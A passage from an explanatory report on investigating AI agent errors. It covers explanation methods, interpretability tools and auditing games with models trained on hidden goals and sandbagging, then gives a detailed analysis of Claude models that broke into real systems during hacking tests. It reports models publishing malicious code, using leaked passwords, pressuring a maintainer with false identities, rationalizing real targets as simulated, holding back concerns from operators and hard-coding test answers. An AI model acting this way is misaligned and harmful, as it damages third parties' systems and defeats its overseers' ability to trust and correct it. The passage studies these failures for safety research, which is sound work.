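Participants beat the model, with an average error of 99.31, but no difference between the two kinds of help was significant. Kruschel and colleagues expect a larger study to find similar results. Their data make this less certain than they suggest, because the published statistics give a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points better with chat to about 15 points worse.

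The explanations may not have caused the improvement over the model. No group worked without them, everyone had the same plots and feedback, and most people can guess that fewer people cycle in strong wind. The plots also showed exactly how this simple model worked, so an assistant had less to add than it might for a complex model.

### Why the results differ

The experiments required participants to know different things.

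| Study | What participants needed to know | Did dialogue help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mindlin and colleagues | How the model behaves | Yes, compared with a full report |
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | What the explanations show | Yes, compared with rereading |
| He and colleagues | Whether a particular prediction is right | Not significantly in accuracy, and people kept fewer correct answers |
| Kruschel and colleagues | How the model behaves and where it goes wrong | No measurable difference from written guidance |

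Someone can know exactly how a model behaves without knowing whether its output is correct. A participant who learned that the income model weighted investment gains heavily could predict its output without knowing whether those gains indicate a high income. Catching an error requires separate knowledge about the right answer, which the supervisor has from the customer's request.

The alternatives to chat also differed in quality. Rereading an explanation that someone didn't understand is unlikely to help much, so chat can easily improve on it. Kruschel and colleagues compared chat with guidance written to answer common questions, which already did much of what a chat would do. An airline whose staff keep asking the same questions might do just as well by answering them in a document.

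Letting people test a model themselves doesn't ensure better decisions either. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021), participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or identified people's professions from short biographies. Some could change the model's inputs and see how its prediction changed. In the reoffending tasks, these participants found the AI's help more useful than people with fixed explanations did, but they did not perform better. They were more likely to focus on attributes such as age and race, and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. The researchers suggest the interactive tool may have reinforced existing biases.

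### Answers from talk and answers from tests

Some answers to the supervisor's questions about the agent come from generating more text and others from running the agent again, though both can look the same in a chat window. Miller distinguishes what, how and why questions by the reasoning they require. People can often answer a what question from the events they observed. To answer a how question, they need to know whether the event would still happen if the situation changed. To answer a why question, they also have to imagine that some events had not happened and consider alternative causes. An agent's log can answer many what questions, but answering how and why questions usually requires new runs.

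The difference matters because further answers from an unfaithful explainer can add confidence without adding evidence. The value of an answer as evidence depends on how much more likely that answer is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer if true) / P(answer if false).

Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 50% chance that the order of the records caused the wrong note, and asks the agent whether it did. If the agent would agree 90% of the time whether or not this was the cause, the ratio of the two rates is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the probability stays at 50% after the agent agrees. If the supervisor then asks for more detail, the model writes each reply after reading its earlier ones, so ten fluent replies would probably be consistent even if the first was wrong. The wording of a question can also influence the reply.

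Now suppose the supervisor reverses the order of the records and reruns the step. Errors have a 95% chance of falling clearly if the order was the cause, and a 5% chance of doing so by luck if it was not. A clear fall then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, which raises the probability that the order was the cause from 50% to 95%. The figures are invented, but they show why one useful test can be more informative than a long conversation.

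New runs are not enough if the system gives the same kind of explanation for each one. Günther and colleagues proved that, for several kinds of explanation, any finite number of explanations can leave every pattern of behaviour on other inputs possible. TalkToModel's what-if answers show directly what the classifier does with the changed data, but its feature rankings still have the weaknesses of LIME and SHAP.

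A chat tool could label each answer as coming from the log, a new run or the model's own guess. If the answer came from a new run, the label should include what changed and how many times the agent ran.

### Testing your own hypothesis

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that people should bring their own hypotheses to an AI, which would give evidence for and against each one instead of recommending a decision and defending it. Miller compares this to asking advice from a friend who comments on your ideas, rather than one who announces the right decision and argues for it.

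In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be one of seven conditions. The software narrows the list to three but leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. If the doctor considers basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the software lists the lesion's features that support it, such as colour and occasional bleeding, and those that count against it, such as asymmetric shape and recent change of colour.

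These hypotheses are about the patient, not about how the software works, and Miller treats the two as separate things that a decision maker has to judge. The supervisor can still investigate the agent the same way, since the cause of the wrong note is a fact about the world, like the cause of a symptom. One hypothesis is that the order of the records caused the wrong note, and another is that a stray remark about May did. The log gives evidence about both, and the supervisor can test each with reruns.

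*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for Miller's approach. It compared giving people evidence for and against hypotheses with giving them a recommendation or only an explanation. People who received evidence for and against hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI, although they rejected good advice slightly more often than people who received recommendations.

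In the loan experiment, the chat about people's own reasons was partly based on Miller's proposal. It did not significantly improve trust or reliance compared with the ordinary preset chat. However, this was a weak test of the proposal because participants still received the AI's recommendation, which Miller would usually leave out.

Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than reading a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) makes the same point. Both recommend weighing evidence for high-stakes decisions when people have time to explore the options. An airline would not investigate every cancellation this way, but it might investigate an error that affects many customers.

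The supervisor also doesn't need to start with an open mind about every possible cause. In a study by Rudolph that Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept every option open did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. If the supervisor suspects that the order of the records is the cause, they can write down before the rerun what result would prove them wrong, such as the May identifier appearing just as often when the June record comes last.

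## Using the model's internals

The supervisor can rerun the note-writing step to establish that the order of the records affects the airline agent's note. The reruns don't show how the model gets from the records to the wrong identifier. It might copy whichever identifier it read last. Or it might mix up the two trips as it reads and treat the May booking as the one to cancel. Either mechanism could produce fewer errors when the June record comes last, but they may need different fixes. Reordering the records should prevent the copying error, but the confusion could return whenever two bookings look alike.

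Model-agnostic methods can find which inputs matter to an agent's action, but none can show the computation between those inputs and the action. Seeing any of that computation requires access to the model's internals.

### A wrong account of a correct sum

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers found inside the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model answered 95 without writing any working. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

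Inside the model, they found two calculations running in parallel.

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrives at a sum near 92.
2. The other path works out the last digit. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum ends in 5. The model seems to have memorized this, as people memorize times tables.
3. The two results combine. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

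Neither path carries a 1. The researchers also checked that the last-digit path affects what the model writes. The same component was active when the model had to work out the year of a journal citation, 1995, from the volume number. When they replaced that component with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to calculate without them. Its explanation, which describes the method taught in school, is therefore plausible but, as far as the researchers could see, unfaithful to how it calculates.

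No attribution score would have revealed this. LIME or SHAP would correctly show that both numbers matter, but they matter in either way of adding them, and both ways give 95. Even a wrong answer might not reveal which method the model used, because 85 could come from a forgotten carry or a poor estimate.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of layers. Researchers have several ways to find out what these numbers represent.

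A probe is a small classifier trained to recognize one property from a model's activations. An airline with access to its agent's activations could collect them from simulated conversations about May and June bookings, train a probe to tell the two apart, and apply it just before the agent writes the identifier. If the probe detected May, the agent might have confused the trips. But Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

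Probes detect only what researchers chose to look for, but a sparse autoencoder can find features that no one specified in advance. It is a second network trained to reconstruct each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic's researchers used similar features to find the two arithmetic paths. Features can also mislead, because a feature may help reconstruct an activation without playing a part in the model's computation.

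Researchers test whether the model uses a piece of information by changing the activations and watching the output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas are active. When Anthropic replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is the internal equivalent of editing a record and rerunning the agent, and it gives much better evidence of a cause than a probe does.

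Other tools turn activations into text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation, h, into a short description. The other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, producing ĥ. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which the researchers measure as

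1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Researchers used a method that produces descriptions of a model's internal activity to investigate an error in tool use. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then reused that answer. They referred to deception only at the point where the model wrote its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which estimates how features affect a particular output, confirmed that the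 model had calculated 491 in advance and relied on it more than on the tool's result. A log would show the mismatch but not where the model got 491.

### Investigations with and without internals

In these case studies, researchers could choose examples where the tools worked. A harder test is whether the tools help someone find a problem they don't know about. To test this, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask investigators to find it.

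In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training. Three of four teams discovered this objective, and the team that failed was limited to the model's inputs and outputs (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). The successful teams could also search the model's training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much the internals contributed.

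Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave a variant of this model to AI investigators. Those with a natural-language autoencoder could find the hidden objective without access to any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The website Noqta (2026) reports success rates of 12% to 15% with the natural-language autoencoder and under 3% without it, so most investigations still failed. The result also depended on which layer the autoencoder read, and explanations from a version trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. When investigators could search the documents from the first stage of training, a simple search worked well and the natural-language autoencoder added nothing.

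In the largest comparison, methods that don't use internals did better. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

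| Help beyond ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many passages for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many openings that the target's replies must continue | No | 51.6% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

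Tools that use a model's internals helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing that behaviour and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The tools raised average success on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

Sparse features helped with some behaviours. For one model that opposed AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two of the tools that don't use internals reached 15.

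The investigator was part of the problem. One target wrote code that passed tests by hard-coding the answers, and its sparse features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Shifting models' activations towards honesty also produced confessions to faults they didn't have, which led to wasted effort. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools. Among the tools that scored high without internals, the best one sends the model raw text without the usual chat formatting, which a customer of a closed model may not be able to do.

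Unlike the airline agent's error, these flaws were all deliberate. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines errors that arose naturally. In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named max and min, and when the researchers renamed them a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

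They then gave an AI predictor the original conversation and asked whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use activation oracles, a natural-language autoencoder or sparse features. None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

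Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictors change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. Their result therefore counts against reading activations, but it doesn't count against testing causes inside the model. It is also encouraging for the supervisor, who can edit the activations and see what happens instead of having to predict it.

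Whether access to internals helps also depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to carry out three kinds of audit, varying the networks' size, their number of queries and how much of the model they could see. More queries and larger auditing networks helped more than access in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had secretly substituted the model's response to a different input. Most of the benefit of access in detecting lies by language models came from the first hidden layer the auditor could see. The first two tasks used small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to agents. But it makes sense that internals are most useful when someone may have tampered with the outputs.

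### Objections to looking inside

Most of these methods are post-hoc too. Researchers train the probe, the dictionary or the describing model after the original model is finished, and nothing guarantees that the result matches the computation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which investigators looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests. Several methods that read or disturbed internals looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after they knew which models were doing this, so the results are weak evidence that the methods would have identified those models without that knowledge.

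Tools that produce text can also produce false statements. A natural-language autoencoder is rewarded in training for rebuilding the activation, whether or not the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contained false statements about the text the model had read. Statements about general themes were more reliable than statements about specific details, and true statements were more likely than false ones to recur at several tokens. For the airline agent, a repeated reference to "the most recent record" would therefore deserve more attention than a single mention of a particular identifier. The researchers could check only statements about the text, so nobody knows how often the statements about the model's reasoning are false.

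*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an activation oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. A reader of the log could then have worked out everything in its answer. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a small model described a film and got three of 14 details wrong. The oracle's answers cast doubt on three statements, two of which were wrong. Asking the model follow-up questions about its own accuracy worked about as well.

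The methods also tend to explain a single step. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding the computation behind a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and that its method captured only a fraction of that computation. An agent's run may contain thousands of words. Text-producing tools are quicker to use, but someone still has to choose where to apply them. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, a model wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but this suspicion often didn't appear in descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens from its long response. An investigator therefore has to trace the error back through the log before choosing where to apply the tools.

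Analyzing a model's internals can be useful despite these limits. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want researchers to stop trying to explain black boxes to users, accept it as technical work on the model.

### Models designed to be understood

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew the more radical conclusion that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use models they can understand directly. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, summarizes the case against post-hoc explanations: they are unstable, often misrepresent the model, and give no formal guarantee of accountability. With an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, the model itself is the explanation. A customer who disputes a refusal can point to the rule they think is wrong.

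Rudin disputed the usual reply that interpretability reduces capability, arguing that for many decisions based on structured data, a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one. That argument works for the airline's refund model, which has a few numerical inputs. But as Leonelli writes, "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree," so the argument doesn't extend to the agent, which has to hold conversations with customers, something no list of rules can do.

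Leonelli proposes having a language model extract facts from the text and a Bayesian network, a diagram of explicit probabilities that experts can inspect, do the reasoning. An airline could more simply let ordinary code choose the booking that matches the dates the customer confirmed. People could then inspect how the code chose the booking, but not how the language model extracted the dates. Leonelli acknowledges that translating language into the Bayesian network's variables is still unsolved.

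Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs instead built a language model designed to be interpretable, the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text, and placed a layer of concepts just before the model's output. The score of each possible next token is the exact sum of contributions from known concepts and from a remainder that the library doesn't cover. Suppressing a concept changes the output directly, without retraining.

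The design also avoids the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP create, because the model was trained to fill in masked words and so learned to represent missing text.

Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer makes the model slightly worse for a given amount of computation, and that this gap did not grow as they increased the computation a thousandfold. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is good evidence that interpretability need not reduce performance more as models grow, at least up to this size. But 8 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the result might not hold for the leading models.

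The exact sum also covers only the last stage of the computation. It shows how the concepts produced a word, but a conventional network still determines which concepts are active. If Steerling-8B wrote the wrong booking identifier, the sum might attribute it to a concept related to travel bookings, or mostly to the remainder, and the supervisor still wouldn't know why the model chose the May identifier. A library of concepts drawn from documents may have no entry for "copy the last identifier".

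### Equally accurate models that work differently

Even if we could see perfectly how one model works, many other models can fit the same data equally well and work differently. Statisticians call this problem the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Which model a company ends up with may depend on chance, such as the random numbers that training starts from.

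IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a study of addition in three other language models, which represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating those positions. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, got 98% of the test sums right. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, explains a related mechanism in which a model represents numbers on several circles and solves a smaller sum on each. These mechanisms may be less different from Claude 3.5 Haiku's than they seem, since a circle that repeats every ten numbers encodes the last digit. The researchers also used different tools to examine the models, which may explain some of the difference.

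The consequences can be serious when models make decisions about people. Suppose the airline trains two refund models, and each makes the wrong decision on 50 of 1,000 test claims. If they are wrong about different claims, their decisions differ on 100 claims, even though they are equally accurate. Whether a customer with one of those claims gets a refund depends on which model the airline happened to install. If the installed model refuses the claim, a faithful explanation might be that it was filed late, but the other model might have approved it regardless of the filing date.

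The explanation is then faithful, but the reason is arbitrary because the airline had no grounds in the data for preferring that model. Interpretable models have the same problem, since many different short lists of rules can also be equally accurate. Rudin saw an advantage here, because if many accurate models exist, one of them may well be simple enough to understand.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An investigator only needs to know how the model that acted worked. A developer should check a fix again after retraining, because the new model may reach the same accuracy in a different way. A customer who contests a decision needs a justification for the rule as well as proof that the model followed it. The airline could at least train several equally accurate models and have a person review the claims they disagree about.

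### Who can look inside

An investigator's access to a model usually depends on who owns it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the access that three kinds of investigator typically have.

| Investigator | Usual access |
|---|---|
| The model's owner | Weights, activations, training data and settings |
| A business that deploys someone else's model | Logs, prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls |
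| An outside regulator or incident team | Inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, unless the owner cooperates |

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that companies are restricting access more as they compete. They have reason to be cautious, since access can expose trade secrets and private data, but the restrictions can apply even after a serious incident. When OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

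An airline that wants to examine internals can choose an open-weight model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released natural-language autoencoders for several of these. If it rents a closed model, it can still keep full logs, rerun the step that failed and put checks around the booking tool. Goyal and colleagues found that more queries or computation can sometimes make up for limited access. The airline can also negotiate with the developer, which might agree to run a specific test for the airline even if it won't release activations. For the wrong cancellation, the developer could change the activations that represent the order of the records and report whether the identifier in the note changes.

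## A worked investigation of an agent that attacked real systems

In 2026 Anthropic investigated some of its own models and had far better access than the airline's supervisor has. It had complete records, the raw chains of thought and the models' activations, and it could rerun a model from any step. It could also check an explanation it had published in July and partly withdrew in September.

The July explanation concerned three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. In these tests, a model has to find secret text on a fictional company's computers. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In their reasoning, the models regularly called the real internet a simulation, so Anthropic reported that they seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed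 the targets were simulated.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that claim. The company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed. It now blames the models' biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justify their own actions, and their recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

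The two explanations call for different fixes. If the models made an honest mistake, closing the internet connection removes the cause. But if a model tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue, the same fault could appear in a task with no configuration error.

### What the models did and said

| Model | What it did | What its reasoning said about the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code in a public software library, then used a password leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it | The internet was a simulation |
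| An unreleased research model | Lost contact with its assigned target, broke into neighbouring systems, and stopped when it recognized a real company | The internet was a replica, and the neighbours were targets for other contestants |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | The company was real but part of the exercise |

The July explanation had combined two different beliefs. Two of the models wrote that their targets were not real, while Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real and seemed to assume that the company had agreed to take part. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but has examined it less closely.

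### Reading the chain of thought

Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. It reached the real internet at about action 30 and had decided to publish the malicious code by about action 70. At action 81 it wrote that the library's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it wrote that an attack on the real library would be wrong, but concluded that it was probably dealing with a simulation. When outside security scanners later installed the code, it described them as scripted parts of the exercise.

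Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize signs of the real internet. It showed each tool output from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the record, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases (about 1%). It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address the question in the other 27%.

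The sample behind these figures is unclear. If three cases make up 1.1%, the total is about 270, so the percentages probably cover only some of the run's actions.

The comparison also put the original model at a disadvantage, because its instructions said that there was no internet access and the fresh copies had not read them. The instructions gave the original model some reason to treat one realistic output as simulated, but that reason should have weakened as the outputs accumulated. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each output is twice as likely if the internet is real as if it is simulated. Ten independent outputs multiply the odds that the internet is real by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the probability from 1% to about 91%.

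In its reasoning, Mythos 5 instead supposed that it was in a simulation elaborate enough to produce everything the real internet would. Each output would then be equally likely in the simulation and on the real internet, so no amount of realistic output could count as evidence against the hypothesis. Anthropic criticizes the model for never testing the idea systematically.

The research model ran such tests and still reached the wrong answer. In its reasoning, it treated 31% of the evidence from this period as a sign of the real internet, while a fresh copy treated 66% of it that way. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. A long and seemingly careful chain of thought therefore did not guarantee a fair reading of the evidence.

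### Asking questions partway through a run

Anthropic questioned a model about a run by cutting off the record at a chosen point, adding a message from a person and sampling the model's reply. Each question went to a separate copy of the run, so the investigators could ask the same question at many points, or in several ways at one point, without one answer affecting the next.

When asked whether its actions might affect real systems, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers shortly after it settled on its plan. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the malicious code, at around action 1,400. The model therefore acknowledged possible effects on real systems most often around the time it committed to the attack, which is hard to reconcile with the July explanation.

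The rate then jumped to about 40% near action 1,690, after a compaction, which replaces an overlong record with a summary. The compaction changed the text the model was reading but not the systems it was attacking, so the model's answers evidently depended on that text as well as on the evidence it had gathered.

The model's answers also depended on the audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the message described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back such concerns when it communicates with people, though it adds that the effect is not large. An invitation to write privately may instead produce more hedging. The experiment does not show which answer is closer to what drove the attack.

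Wording mattered too. A general question such as what was going on often got a different answer from a direct question about the internet connection. Further questions could also reverse an answer:

- When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it lowered its estimate that the target was real from 5% to at most 1% or 2%, although it had received no new evidence.
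- Opus 4.7 said in 75% of answers that it had permission to access the company's system. When the investigators asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not.
- The investigators told the research model that it had explained away signs of the real internet, and asked whether this was biased. It agreed at least partly in every answer.

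The last question is leading, so a model might agree just to please the questioner. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time when asked about its own run. But a supervisor who asked any of these models only one question would have received an answer that the model might reverse if questioned again.

### Rerunning the model with an edited record

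For resampling, Anthropic edited the record at a point shortly before the action to be explained and compared how often the action occurred with and without the edit. One such edit added details to a tool's output that suggested a real website. This method does not rely on the model's account of itself. In reruns that lasted several actions, a second model wrote the tools' replies. Another model judged whether the action had occurred.

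For Mythos 5, the investigators chose action 58, when it was exploring what it could reach, and action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. At action 67, the model wrote that the internet might be real in about 11% of reruns without added signs of a real system and 88% with them. It acted outside the test network in about 45% of reruns either way. At action 58, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of reruns, whether the added details suggested a real system, suggested a simulation or were absent.

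This is the best evidence against the July explanation. If the attack depended on the belief that the internet was simulated, evidence that weakened the belief should have made the attack less common. But the result doesn't rule out every version of the explanation, because a model could write that a target may be real, and consider that more likely than before, without concluding that it is real, and still act on the assumption of a simulation. In one rerun, the model wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

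A stronger edit did change the model's behavior. When the investigators added a line stating that the site was live on the public internet and was not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the code by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its beliefs about what was real therefore did affect its actions, but only when the record was unambiguous.

Anthropic also tested whether the model continued partly because it had already started. It inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the point being tested.

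| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder lost much of its effect after a single turn. Anthropic calls this "momentum" and suspects it also contributed to the biased reading of new evidence. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents.

#### When reruns support the model's account

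Resampling can support a model's stated reason as well as undermine it. Opus 4.7 had written that its target was real but part of the exercise. Without edits, it acted against the company in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate, to 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A message from the operator prohibiting access lowered it to zero.

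This fits the model's claim that it thought it had permission, but doesn't prove it. A model might obey a prohibition because it is an instruction, whatever the model had assumed before.

The reruns supported the research model's stated reason for stopping but showed that stopping was unusual. In the original run, the model recognized a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when a fictitious name replaced the real one. Someone who had only the original record might have expected the model to stop whenever it recognized a real company.

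Anthropic doesn't know how likely the model was to stop eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if the same reasoning kept leading it to continue, it might never stop.

The investigators also wrote the opening words of the research model's reasoning. The model stopped in every rerun when they wrote that the environment was real, and in none when they wrote that it was simulated. Neutral words raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%. The edit itself may have had some effect regardless of its content, so an experiment like this needs a neutral edit for comparison.

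Anthropic acknowledges that its edits and invented tool replies cannot perfectly reproduce the original conditions. The reruns also begin partway through, so a model may continue harmful behaviour already in its record. The reruns are better at showing what would have changed the next few actions than why the model began behaving harmfully.

### Reading the activations

Anthropic used two tools to look for differences between what the models wrote and their internal state. The natural-language autoencoder turns activations into written descriptions, and the template lens scores how closely an activation resembles those that typically come before a given word.

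Where Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the template lens detected words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions, versus 8.2% in comparable passages. Anthropic also examined 234 actions whose reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. In one case, the reasoning referred to a simulated payment page, but the description indicated that a real one had loaded.

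These results are only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down. The difference in the first result is small. For the second, Anthropic gives no comparison with passages about systems that really were simulated, so the 19% could include many false alarms. The autoencoder can also produce false details, and the template lens scores only single words.

The descriptions of Mythos 5's answers to questions are even harder to interpret. In 103 (4%) of 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless, the autoencoder repeatedly described the model as rationalizing, for example as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that these descriptions may only summarize the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated.

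For comparison, the investigators asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it went on with the task anyway. The autoencoder reliably indicated rationalization in 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If those were the other 15 answers, finding none is weak evidence of a difference, because at the same rate of about 5% there would be a 48% chance of seeing no cases in 15 answers.

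### Which methods to trust

Anthropic writes that in practice it trusts the model's chain of thought and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising, because the same document withdraws a claim based on the chain of thought. Experience helps investigators understand what a model wrote, but not judge whether it is true. Anthropic notes that both methods depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, while resampling and reading activations do not.

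The other two methods warrant caution because their results are sensitive to technical details and leave more room for interpretation, as the neutral edit and the autoencoder's ambiguous descriptions show. Anthropic also relied on language models to classify most of the text and could not check every label. It is most confident in comparisons between conditions, such as those in the resampling experiments, because they depend less on whether the classifier's overall rate is accurate.

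That last point is a better guide than the general preference for one kind of evidence. In July Anthropic took the model's statements at face value. In September it compared them with statements from fresh copies and with answers given at other points in the run and to a different audience. The chain of thought became much more informative once the investigators tried to explain it instead of accepting it as the explanation.

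Resampling should carry more weight than either kind of self-report when the question is about cause. Only the reruns showed that Mythos 5 could mention far more often that its target might be real and still attack just as often.

### A second investigation of the same model

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had an incident while running hacking tests on seven models, which it had deliberately given internet access. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious run, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) states that it caused no real-world harm.

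The Institute was more careful in August than Anthropic had been in July, writing that it could not yet tell how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario and that its analysis gave a mixed picture. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage of the model's reasoning in which it calls the code-sharing site GitHub "genuinely real", yet the model apparently still concluded that the developers on it were part of the exercise.

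Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined that conclusion for the Institute. They started from the summary that compaction produced just before the model submitted its malicious code. The summary called real people "personas", so a false assumption could pass from one part of the run to the next, like the wrong identifier in the airline agent's note. The researchers replaced such terms with neutral ones and then added up to 16 clarifications, including a statement that the maintainer had no known connection to the exercise.

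For each edited summary, they had the model continue its task in some reruns, for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, and answer direct questions about the maintainer in others. This let them compare what the model did with what it said in the same situation.

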